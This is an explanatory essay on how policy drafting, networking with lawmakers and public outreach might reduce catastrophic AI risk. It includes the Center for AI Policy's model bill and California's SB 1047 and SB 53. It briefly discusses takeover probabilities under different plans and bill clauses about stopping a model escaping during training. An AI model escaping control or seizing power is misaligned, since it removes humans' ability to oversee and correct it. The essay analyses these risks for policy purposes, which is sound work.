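# Policy preparation, network building and public education as ways for individuals to reduce catastrophic risk from AI

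## The three activities and the argument for them

Catastrophic risk from AI is the chance that advanced AI causes death or loss of human control on a vast scale, through misuse, accident or AI systems acting against human intentions. Much of the work to reduce it is technical, such as research on alignment, which means getting an AI system's goals to match what people want. A smaller group tries to influence the people who decide how companies build and release AI. Most of them prepare policies, build networks or educate the public. This work doesn't require a computer science degree, and it attracts lawyers, former legislative aides, journalists and campaigners.

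### What the work consists of

Policy preparation means working out measures, down to draft legal text, before a majority supports them. A drafter might spend a week on a single rule, such as one requiring companies to report serious AI incidents to a government office. The drafter looks up how aviation and cybersecurity law define an incident, writes a definition that a company's lawyers could not easily get around, asks an engineer whether the company would have the information, and cuts the result to two pages for a legislator's aide. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm recommends proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation and sound enough to survive technical scrutiny, and wants staffers to have seen them well before a crisis.

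Network building means forming lasting, trusting relationships with lawmakers, their staff, officials, diplomats and others who shape decisions. The work is mostly meetings, more of them with staff than with elected members. In a given week, a network builder might answer a committee aide's question, introduce a biosecurity researcher to an official and learn that a useful contact is changing jobs. Little of this work produces anything visible. The case for it rests on gabsherm's observation that members of Congress take their cues from people they already trust, often their own staff, before they turn to outside experts.

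Public education means explaining the risk to people outside government and the AI field, through media, books, film or conversation. In a single week, someone doing it might record a podcast, rewrite a video script that test viewers misunderstood, and speak at a public library. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian nonprofit that has warned of human extinction from AI for many years. Its *Take Action* advises volunteers to favour communication that reaches many people at once, so a podcast with a few hundred listeners may be a better use of time than a private talk. It also asks them to be candid and to avoid language that makes the subject partisan.

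People who do any of these three activities for a living are advocates. Their job is to bring proposals or warnings to decision-makers or the public, whereas researchers produce analysis.

The activities depend on one another. A draft bill won't be introduced unless someone takes it to a legislator. An advocate who knows every aide on a committee will achieve little without a specific proposal. A lawmaker who likes both the advocate and the bill may still decline to support it if voters would punish the vote or not notice it. MIRI bases its case for public education on this last point, that leaders respond to their constituents, but concedes that raising awareness "can't save the world on its own".

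### Kingdon's streams and the Overton window

Much of the thinking behind this work comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on more than 240 interviews with people involved in US federal policy, mainly on health and transport, to explain why governments take up some problems and not others. Signé's *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026) also starts from governments' limited attention, and adds that some policies reach the agenda but never become law.

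Kingdon described three separate streams in policymaking. In the problem stream, events and statistics persuade people that something is wrong and that government should deal with it. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, often for years and before anyone has asked for them. In the politics stream, elections, changes of government and the national mood alter what those in power want to do. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that these can happen in any order, not only the tidy one in which officials notice a problem, experts devise solutions and politicians pick the best. Attention often moves elsewhere before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so a solution may have to exist before the problem gets attention.

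Occasionally the streams meet and open a policy window, a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide, so that a large change can pass. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis note that these windows are often fleeting. The Commons Library's guide for campaigners, *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, lists what can open one: a new problem or a new definition of an old one, a change of administration or parliament, or a change in the national mood. Only some of these come on a known date. Crossley (2022), in *The opening of a policy window*, quotes a policy analyst from Kingdon's book who compared people seeking change to surfers, who miss their chance if they're "not ready to paddle when the big wave comes along".

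According to Cairney and Zahariadis, most policy windows close before anyone can use them. Most preparation therefore comes to nothing, and a failed draft is weak evidence against drafting. This also makes the strategy hard to refute, because its defenders can always answer that a usable window has not opened yet.

Some well-known crises have led to laws based on proposals written beforehand. After the financial collapse of 2008, Congress passed a bank rescue within days, and gabsherm traces its terms to a three-page proposal that the US Treasury had drafted months earlier. When the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020, a federal commission had already published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity, and the incident-reporting law of 2022 drew heavily on them. Surveillance proposals that had lacked support before September 2001 became the core of the PATRIOT Act within weeks of the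 attacks. These examples were chosen because they succeeded, and they leave out prepared texts that nobody took up. They show that text written in advance can decide what passes, but not whether an outside group can supply it, since gabsherm acknowledges that in all three cases the text came from people inside government. The PATRIOT Act also shows that being prepared can help a proposal pass in a crisis even if it is unwise.

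The other borrowed idea is the Overton window. Joseph Overton was a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s he wanted to show potential donors how an organisation that neither contests elections nor votes on bills can still affect policy, according to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025). After he died in 2003, Lehman (2009), a colleague who helped to name the window, built a presentation around it. The center's first published article on the idea for general readers, an essay by Russell (2006), asks them to picture a yardstick standing on end, with every possible policy on an issue marked from one extreme to the other. Only part of that range, the window, is politically possible at any time. Constituents' ideas set its limits, and politicians who want to win re-election almost always stay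 inside it. A campaign for any policy outside it will fail, however vigorous. Overton therefore concluded that a think tank should put more effort into educating lawmakers and the public, which moves the window, than into pressing for particular bills.

His usual example was schooling in Michigan, where no politician in the 1980s could seriously consider charter schools, but by 2006 they were well established. The evidence is weak, because the story comes from a think tank that favoured the change and Russell does not separate its influence from other causes. The story is more convincing as a description of how elected politicians behave.

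The two accounts give somewhat different advice. Overton thought that public opinion has to move before a bold proposal is worth pressing, and that can be slow. The Mackinac Center cites the American campaign against drunk driving, which began in 1980 and took decades to reach tough penalties in every state. Many people who worry about AI think they have far less time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that his median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. On that timetable, a gradual change of opinion would come too late unless events speed it up. This helps explain why the field puts so much weight on crises and on having policy text ready for them.

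### The argument, step by step

The argument for putting more people into this work assumes that AI could soon become dangerous enough to justify the effort. It holds that competing companies leave out safeguards they already know about, and that governments can change those companies' incentives. But governments will do so only if policymakers understand the problem and have a measure ready to adopt, and very few people are working to inform them or prepare such measures.

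Many of the argument's opponents reject that premise. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described a future in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the responses in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The loudest objection was that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is nothing to slow down. The journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that a chasm separates people who think superintelligence would be close to all-powerful from those who, like him, do not. Mowshowitz believes superintelligence is near, but agrees that anyone who does not should oppose the plan.

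Ratings from SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI developers manage risk, provide some evidence about how companies behave. By mid-2026, the highest overall score it had given was 35 percent, to Anthropic. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would have scored 59 percent, so every company rated lacked measures that at least one other developer had found workable. Competition is a plausible reason for these gaps, but the scores cannot distinguish it from inattention or honest disagreement about what helps. Even adopting all of these practices would leave a risk from superintelligence, since no one has shown how to align one.

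The main reason to involve governments is that a rule binding all competitors keeps the careful ones from being put at a disadvantage. However, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, favoured some government action in *Practical steps to take now that AI risk is mainstream* (June 2023) but thought it possible that governments would raise the risk overall. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, fears that early rules will lock in the wrong approach, and he distrusts the US government enough to want only light regulation. A national rule also doesn't bind competitors abroad. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo responds that the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

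The claim that governments need understanding and a ready measure is harder to defend as it stands. Specialists have recommended for years that companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for a dangerous sequence. This screening is cheap, and the US government's own AI Action Plan mentions it, but by July 2026 it was still not mandatory. Understanding and a ready measure were evidently not enough. Political will was missing, meaning the readiness of those in power to make sacrifices to act on a problem.

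Understanding may not always be necessary either. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests taking governments' level of interest as given and finding measures that also serve goals they already have, such as preparing for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. She insists that the measures really serve those goals. She also thinks it reasonable to assume that important people would care more if they knew more, but adds that the assumption has limits. Ball has reported one of these limits from the AI summit in Delhi. He found that some people in international policy circles have heard about very powerful AI and dismiss the talk as an American construct.

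Others would wait for a warning shot, an AI incident that does limited harm but shows that a much worse one is possible. Aviation and nuclear power got many of their safety rules after accidents. The usual reply, from Kingdon, is that an incident changes policy only if people can recognise what it means and have a response available. The AI incidents of summer and autumn 2026 tested both views.

The least disputed step in the argument is that few people do this work. Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates that thousands of people work full-time on reducing the main AI risks, while more than 100,000 are speeding AI up. His *What would actually reduce AI risk* counts technical researchers among those thousands. A 2025 estimate put the non-technical side at roughly 500 people in about 45 organisations, with several times as many researchers as advocates. Industry has more than 3,500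 registered federal AI lobbyists in Washington alone, according to gabsherm. Such small numbers suggest that one more person could make a difference, for better or worse. The researcher Richard Ngo has argued that alarm without concrete proposals tends to turn into a race to build AI, and gives the founding of OpenAI as an example. Todd warns that every intervention on his list could easily make things worse.

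### What political will might be worth

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, sorted possible futures by how hard the world tries to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, and estimated the chance of takeover in each. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA and posts as Charbel Raphael, tabulated the first version of these estimates. Eli Lifland, who wrote *AI 2040* with Greenblatt and four others, made separate estimates for very similar plans. *What Is AI 2040* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's estimates as chances of avoiding a takeover, which the table converts to chances of takeover.

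| Plan | What happens | Chance of this future (Greenblatt) | Takeover risk (Greenblatt, first version) | Takeover risk (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown | 5% | 7% | 28% |
| B | The US government buys time for safety without China's agreement | 10% | 13% | 50% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 25% | 20% | 60% |
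| D | Companies race; perhaps ten people in each try to put safeguards in place | 45% | 45% | 75% |
| E | Less effort than in Plan D | 15% | 75% | no estimate |

Multiplying each of Greenblatt's risks by the chance of that future and adding the results gives an overall takeover risk of about 38 percent. The same calculation can estimate the effect of greater political will. If advocates could move ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the overall risk would fall by a tenth of the difference between Plan D's 45 percent risk and Plan A's 7 percent, or 3.8 points. Greenblatt later raised his figure for Plan A to about 19 percent and left Plan D at about 45. With those figures, the same shift would lower the overall risk by 2.6 points, and the risk under Plan A would be 58 percent lower than under Plan D, instead of 84 percent lower.

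These figures are one researcher's judgements, since there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a rate. Greenblatt came second among 413 entrants in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, as thezvi notes, but skill at predicting next year's AI systems may not carry over to an event that has never happened. His co-authors' estimates differ considerably from his. Lifland's estimate of the risk under Plan A is four times Greenblatt's first figure. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Kokotajlo, another co-author, told Rodriguez and Cox in their interview that the chance of total catastrophe is roughly 15 percent even under Plan A.

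The disagreement affects how much can be achieved without a treaty. In Greenblatt's first estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan C removes 25 points of risk and everything beyond that removes only 13 more, so modest pressure on companies would be worth a great deal even if no treaty ever came. In Lifland's estimates, moving from D to C removes 15 points and moving from C to A removes 32, so most of the benefit depends on an agreement with China. *AI 2040* describes such an agreement as unlikely, with Rodriguez and Cox putting the chance at 5 to 20 percent and Hamamoto at 3 to 15 percent.

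The effect of an error in these numbers depends on its direction. If the risk under Plan D is really 2 percent and Plan A would halve it, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the overall risk by a tenth of a percentage point. The harms of a slowdown, from delayed medicines to the extra power it gives governments, could easily outweigh that. This is roughly where Ball and those who advocate more disagree. If the figure for Plan A is too optimistic, political will is still valuable but should go toward a different measure. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, doubts that Plan A would work as written and hopes that trying it would persuade leaders to shut down development altogether.

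The worst error would be to rank the plans wrongly, and Segerie's criticism of Plan B suggests this may have happened. Plan B assumes that the United States can spare one to three years for safety work, but Segerie objects that competition from China may leave no such margin. In *AI 2040* itself, Plan B leads to sabotage and the threat of war. Advocates who persuaded a government that superintelligence matters would have made things worse if the result was an arms race.

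### From distrust of outreach to support for it

Fear of that outcome once kept many people who worried about AI away from politics. In November 2022 Akash Wasil, Olivia Jimenez and Thomas Larsen published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on "buying time"* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. They wanted people to slow the arrival of dangerous AI so that safety research could catch up. The prevailing view in the discussion was that people would do outreach badly and that bad outreach does harm. The following month, the researcher Katja Grace examined the community's aversion to slowing AI in an essay. The caution was reasonable given what people knew then. ChatGPT was new or not yet out, hardly any politician had raised the subject, and a clumsy first attempt might have left a lasting bad impression.

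In May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Days later, 80,000 Hours judged that persuading people to act would now be easier and guessed that more attention would do good, though the writer was "very uncertain". But *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, published that summer, listed standards and monitoring among four promising kinds of work and said that people concerned with existential risk gave them little emphasis.

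MIRI, which had spent most of its history on technical research, then made communication with policymakers and the public its priority, and by October 2024 it was expanding its communications and technical governance teams. One concern in the discussion under *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* was that people who look like allies to outsiders would publicly call each other wrong, giving everyone else an excuse to ignore them all. Meanwhile, politics was moving away from AI safety. At the Paris summit of early 2025, the US vice president, JD Vance, announced, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", and Whittlestone responded by urging her colleagues to make the case more widely, find measures that suited the moment and draft others for later.

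By 2026 many of the people who had once distrusted outreach supported it. Todd included "wake up the world" in a list of priorities chosen to appeal to people with opposing views, along with preparing a slowdown before the political will for it exists. Greenblatt, a technical researcher, said that pushing for something like Plan A was worthwhile, although he expected that it would not happen. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, argued that many of the next people hired by research organisations would achieve more by helping the field grow. Ball and Ngo kept their objections. Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, in 2023, and he later started the *AI 2040* project and had the final say on its content, as Hamamoto records.

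## The Center for AI Policy and its model bill, 2023 to 2025

Larsen's Center for AI Policy (CAIP) drafted legislation, took it directly to Congress and openly told lawmakers that it feared AI could cause human extinction, an approach most groups worried about AI had avoided. Its founders believed that governments would probably have to hold back unsafe AI development for several years, and would first need to understand the risks and secure computing resources. Lightspeed Grants and private donors provided the initial funding. In a comment to a federal advisory committee, Larsen (2023) described a team with experience in safety research, communications, policy and law. The team grew to about ten people. Jason Green-Lowe, initially the legislative director, later succeeded Larsen as executive director.

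Other AI policy groups were also new to Washington. That October, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded ones had recently appeared. Most had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats AI catastrophe as a priority.

### What the 2024 bill would have done

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill, or complete text that any member of Congress could introduce. CAIP's announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists provisions for a new federal agency, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, emergency powers and whistleblower protection. Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) went through the bill section by section in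 *RTFB*.

The bill sorted AI systems into four levels of concern. Systems trained with fewer than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) started at the lowest level and faced no restrictions. Those trained with more were of medium concern, and their developers had to register and test them. A high-concern system had at least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or was close to the most advanced in existence. The bill did not yet define "extremely high-concern" systems. The agency would have had 12 months to define them and 30 months to set the conditions for releasing them.

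Anyone working with a high-concern system would have needed separate permits to run the hardware, train the system, hold its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deploy it. Each permit covered one system, so a substantial change would have required a new application. Panels of three officials, chosen at random, would have scored each application within 60 days. For a training permit, they would have considered how well the developer could predict the system's capabilities, whether it had a plan to halt if the predictions failed, and how it would stop the model from escaping during training. A developer whose application was rejected could have appealed to a board and then to the courts. Makers of tools for narrow tasks, such as weather forecasting or fraud detection, could have filled in a form of less than two pages instead.

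The president would have appointed the head of the agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with the Senate's consent. Its senior staff could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading AI company in the previous three years. The president could also have declared an AI emergency for up to a year, or longer if Congress agreed. During an emergency the government could have suspended permits, seized model weights, restricted access to hardware or stopped all frontier development. People harmed by an AI system could have sued its developer, in many cases without proving negligence. A developer could not have escaped liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the system's misbehaviour.

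### From an idea to legal text

Many people agree that a company should notice if a model becomes dangerous during training, and should then stop, but no court could enforce a requirement worded that way. CAIP's rule for medium-concern systems shows what a drafter has to add to make it enforceable.

| Element | What the drafter must settle | The 2024 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What kind of system the rule covers | One with a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose major security risks |
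| Threshold | How anyone can tell | At least 10²⁴ FLOP in the final training run |
| Duty | What the developer must do | Register the training plan, test every month, and report and stop training if the system scores 80 percent on any of the listed tests |
| Enforcer | Who supervises | The new agency, which also issues the permit needed to continue |
| Penalty | What happens to those who disobey | Six months to a year in prison for sabotaging a test score; 10 to 25 years for training after the agency has refused a permit |

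Much of the benefit of writing these choices down is that people can dispute each of them. Mowshowitz thought the FLOP threshold was too low. He also noticed that the bill made it a misdemeanour to use or improve a frontier model without ever applying for a permit, but a felony to do so after applying and being refused, so a company planning to break the law would have done better not to apply.

Congressional staff often asked CAIP which department would run the new office that would enforce its bill. Green-Lowe's team talked to employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the obvious candidate, and learned that it was not a regulator and did not want to become one. The team eventually settled on a new office in the Commerce Department. Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same arrangement in December 2024, though he did not necessarily get the idea from CAIP. Drafters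 can easily neglect the question of who will enforce a bill. One version of the FRONTIER Act, a later congressional bill, created the official who would carry out most of its rules in a single line of the definitions section.

### Objections and a second version

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Another critic, Matt Mittelsteadt, attacked a clause under which courts would amend any unconstitutional part of the law instead of striking it out. Mowshowitz defended that clause and supported most of the bill's core ideas, which makes his objections harder to dismiss. He objected that the panels could consider an applicant's reputation, which would let officials turn away a company they disliked. He also objected that the bill left most of the scoring criteria to the agency, so a developer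 might spend a fortune on a model without knowing whether it could release it. He concluded that the criteria would in practice rule out publishing the weights of any high-concern model, since a developer cannot monitor or withdraw copies that anyone can download. He thought that result was correct, and he expected supporters of open models to fight any bill that produced it.

CAIP promoted a sweeping bill to the press before any member of Congress had agreed to sponsor it. A reader on LessWrong called this an act of integrity but feared that it would shrink the Overton window instead of widening it.

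CAIP's proposals became more modest. In July 2024, it asked Congress for cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection, and acknowledged that an election year was a bad time for major legislation (Center for AI Policy, *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan*, 2024). Its revised model bill, released in April 2025, exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Independent auditors would examine a system, and the agency would review the audit before issuing a permit. Green-Lowe estimated that the policies CAIP supported would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. A dollar threshold reassures small companies, but it exempts more capable systems each year as computing gets cheaper.

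### Meetings held and text adopted

By the launch of the first bill, CAIP had held about 80 meetings on it on Capitol Hill. According to a former employee, CAIP held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff over two years, or about four a week. The group also held eight briefings that reached over 150 staffers, and a demonstration day at which research teams showed Representative Bill Foster and others what AI systems could do. Green-Lowe estimated that the average staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so by his estimate a single half-hour meeting could double that time.

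These figures measure CAIP's effort. There is much less evidence of its effect, and nearly all of it comes from CAIP itself. The 2024 bill had no sponsor when it came out, and the former employee's list of achievements doesn't mention a later one. The strongest achievement listed is that three offices accepted CAIP's edits to bills they were drafting. One edit widened the powers of a safety office, and another protected the financial independence of safety officials. The list doesn't name the bills, so outsiders can't check whether the changes survived. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases, which suggests they found its endorsement useful, but they had already written the bills. Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom CAIP had endorsed as a candidate, sent AI companies a letter about their security commitments that echoed phrases from CAIP's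 candidate survey.

The former employee said nobody really knew whether the work had made a difference. CAIP was building relationships for a later moment, and it closed before that moment came. This is a fair defence under Kingdon's account of policy windows, but it would be hard to disprove even if it were wrong.

### Green-Lowe's orphaned policies

While CAIP was running out of money, Green-Lowe wrote seven posts on LessWrong under the title *An Activist View of AI Governance*. They began as an appeal for donations, so he had an interest in the conclusion. He argued that AI companies take excessive risks because their executives gain most of the benefit of an early release and bear little of the harm. He thought researchers already understood this problem well enough, but changing those incentives required defeating well-funded opponents, which a good idea in a research paper does not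 do. He argued that busy politicians will pick up a finished proposal before a survey of options, and that advocates have to bring it to them, explain it and come back when the staff changes. Green-Lowe thought the field had its priorities backwards, with about three researchers for every advocate.

As evidence, he listed eleven "orphaned" policies, meaning good ideas that nobody had developed in enough detail or was bringing to decision-makers. They were a commitment by AI companies to share windfall profits, an antitrust waiver, strict liability, visas for AI researchers, compulsory insurance, public grants for safety research, an international crisis hotline, monitoring of computing power, a boycott of autonomous weapons, industry standards, and better access to models for researchers.

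One reader replied that a healthy field should have many more ideas than drafts, because some proposals look good at first and turn out to be useless or harmful. The reader's quick assessment was that only about four of the eleven were clearly good. Green-Lowe agreed about the number of ideas but objected that people were spending far longer on producing them than on choosing one and writing it up. CAIP's own experience complicates his argument. Its bill had a full text and paid advocates but still found no sponsor, while two of the orphaned proposals have since done better.

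#### The antitrust waiver

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to delay a dangerous AI model could look like a conspiracy to limit supply. Green-Lowe wanted someone to draft a letter in which the Justice Department would promise not to prosecute AI companies for discussing minimum safety standards. He thought executives used the law as an excuse to avoid such talks, and that the companies weren't really afraid of prosecution.

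Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, had the text of an amendment by June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would let companies share information about defined security risks, including loss of control over an AI system. It would also let them agree to delay training or release if they first notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in writing. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for no other substantial purpose.

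On July 23 Latta joined Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representative George Whitesides in introducing a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. Schiff's office presented it mainly as a defence against distillation, in which a foreign rival copies a model by querying it repeatedly (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The bill also covers limited delays, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Banks's office (2026) quoted supporters including Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent". This was close to Green-Lowe's reasoning, but there is no evidence that the sponsors had read his list.

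A lawsuit soon suggested that the legal danger was more than an excuse. Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026 for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. The complaint drew on the companies' public statements, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating on pace would need a waiver. Green-Lowe's letter would not have protected the companies, because a promise by prosecutors doesn't stop private citizens from suing. Latta's text would have given them a defence in any antitrust case.

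The idea now has sponsors in both parties, but it isn't law. AIP's bill tracker page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), shows no action in the House after introduction. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that the FTC's chair doubted the companies' sincerity when they asked for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. Some people doubt that an exemption is necessary, but Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the existing ways to get an official opinion often take months, which is too long for urgent safety work.

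#### Strict liability

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must prove that the company was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement, and courts have long applied it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Green-Lowe wanted a draft ready for each of the 50 states. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a draft that leaves the state's name blank, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It also published a companion bill on product liability.

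The strict liability bill covers developers who have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a training run, a hundred times CAIP's 2024 threshold. They would be liable if their model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a significant disruption of critical infrastructure or over $1 billion in property damage. Victims and the state's attorney general could sue. The attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the harm was to infrastructure. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for any foreseeable catastrophe that followed.

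The draft still needs work. Its rule on published weights applies to any "high-capability AI model", a term missing from the definitions section, and a defendant's lawyers would attack that gap first. A larger limit is that a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, however many people its model kills. Compulsory insurance, another of the policies that Green-Lowe described as orphaned, is meant to address this, and CAIP's 2024 bill would have let the agency require it. The institute has done the drafting that Green-Lowe asked for, but a legislator in each state would still have to introduce the bill and win the votes to pass it.

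### Why the money ran out

In 2025 Green-Lowe wrote that the Center for AI Policy's usual donors had declined to fund further work and that it had 30 days of funding left. The center laid off most of its staff and stopped most work in June. It kept a small reserve for reviewing federal bills in confidence, and said that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

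CAIP's lack of money is well documented, but the funders' reasons are known mainly from people on CAIP's side. The former employee heard from several people familiar with the funding world that the group had hired too fast, put some people in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Disagreements about direction contributed to the early departure of two founding members. The employee's conversations are only second-hand evidence of what funders thought, but they led the employee, who had expected to blame a general dislike of advocacy, to give more weight to CAIP's own mistakes.

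Tax law was an obstacle, because gifts to an American nonprofit that mainly lobbies are not tax-deductible and many foundations can't make them. Public grant records also show that several large funders of AI safety rarely or never supported such groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund was an exception, and gave money to CAIP and others.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, also expressed doubts about strategy, though not about CAIP in particular. He wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on how to respond to advanced AI. By 2023 he had a list of policies that he tentatively expected to help. A funder that unsure about which laws would be good had reason to hesitate over supporting a group trying to pass one. Green-Lowe's less charitable explanation is that the main funders judge grants too informally and employ mostly academic researchers,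 who favour research. That is his inference, and he was one of the applicants they had turned down.

The hardest reason to confirm is that funders feared advocacy would backfire. The former employee believed that funders demanded more of advocates than of researchers because they worried about making AI safety partisan or locking in a bad law. None of the people the employee consulted said that CAIP had done more harm than good, but few people would say that to someone who had just lost a job there.

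## California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

While the Center for AI Policy looked for a sponsor in Congress, a bill with similar aims, SB 1047, was moving through the California legislature. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The New York Times reported that he got the idea at "A.I. salons" in the city, where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. Scott Alexander's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten that quotes the Times account, credits three outside groups with many of the bill's details and much of its support.

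These groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they proposed it, helped to shape it and campaigned for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the political arm of a research nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks, and its senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote the public guide to the bill's amendments. Encode Justice, now called Encode, was a youth organisation that Sneha Revanur had founded at 15. Sunny Gandhi ran its political work. Economic Security California Action, led by Teri Olle, promoted both the safety rules and a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

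The Secure AI Project replaced the Action Fund as a sponsor for Wiener's second bill, SB 53, and Calvin moved to Encode as general counsel. Four organisations therefore sponsored the two bills, and the same few names recur in their statements. Wiener's staff and the legislature's lawyers also worked on the texts, so the sponsors' spokespeople were not the only contributors, but the public record suggests a core of perhaps ten people.

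### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan specific enough for an outsider to check. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack, or a model committing serious crimes with little human oversight. Damage of $500 million from either of the last two also counted. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model.

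Unlike the Center for AI Policy's bill, SB 1047 did not require a permit. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the attorney general could have sued those who failed to take reasonable care. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* objected that an earlier, harsher version would require developers to guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models, and would make them criminally liable if they were wrong. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained that Wiener amended the bill in August 2024 after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers.

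The concessions did not end the opposition. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* listed Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the opponents. Representative Zoe Lofgren and seven other California members of Congress wrote a letter opposing the bill. Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. Both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

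In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill decided which models to cover. He wrote that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill should have considered where companies used a system, and wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI was developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

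In his office's statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor's office had not offered this advice while there was time to change the text. He also said that Newsom was criticising the bill for going both too far and not far enough. The second criticism has some merit, since covering small models would have meant regulating many more companies.

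### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom convened a group of experts to work out what the state should do. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which had 23 authors, presented the group's findings in June 2025. It took "trust but verify" as its principle and recommended that AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It also favoured independent assessment of risks, but did not endorse any particular bill.

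This gave the sponsors a published account of what a reluctant governor might sign, which advocates rarely get. The Secure AI Project and its allies wrote a letter matching parts of SB 53 to individual recommendations in the report. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for senators, reproduces the letter and lists 48 supporters, including the Future of Life Institute and the state's labour federation. It also lists eight opponents, all of them business associations.

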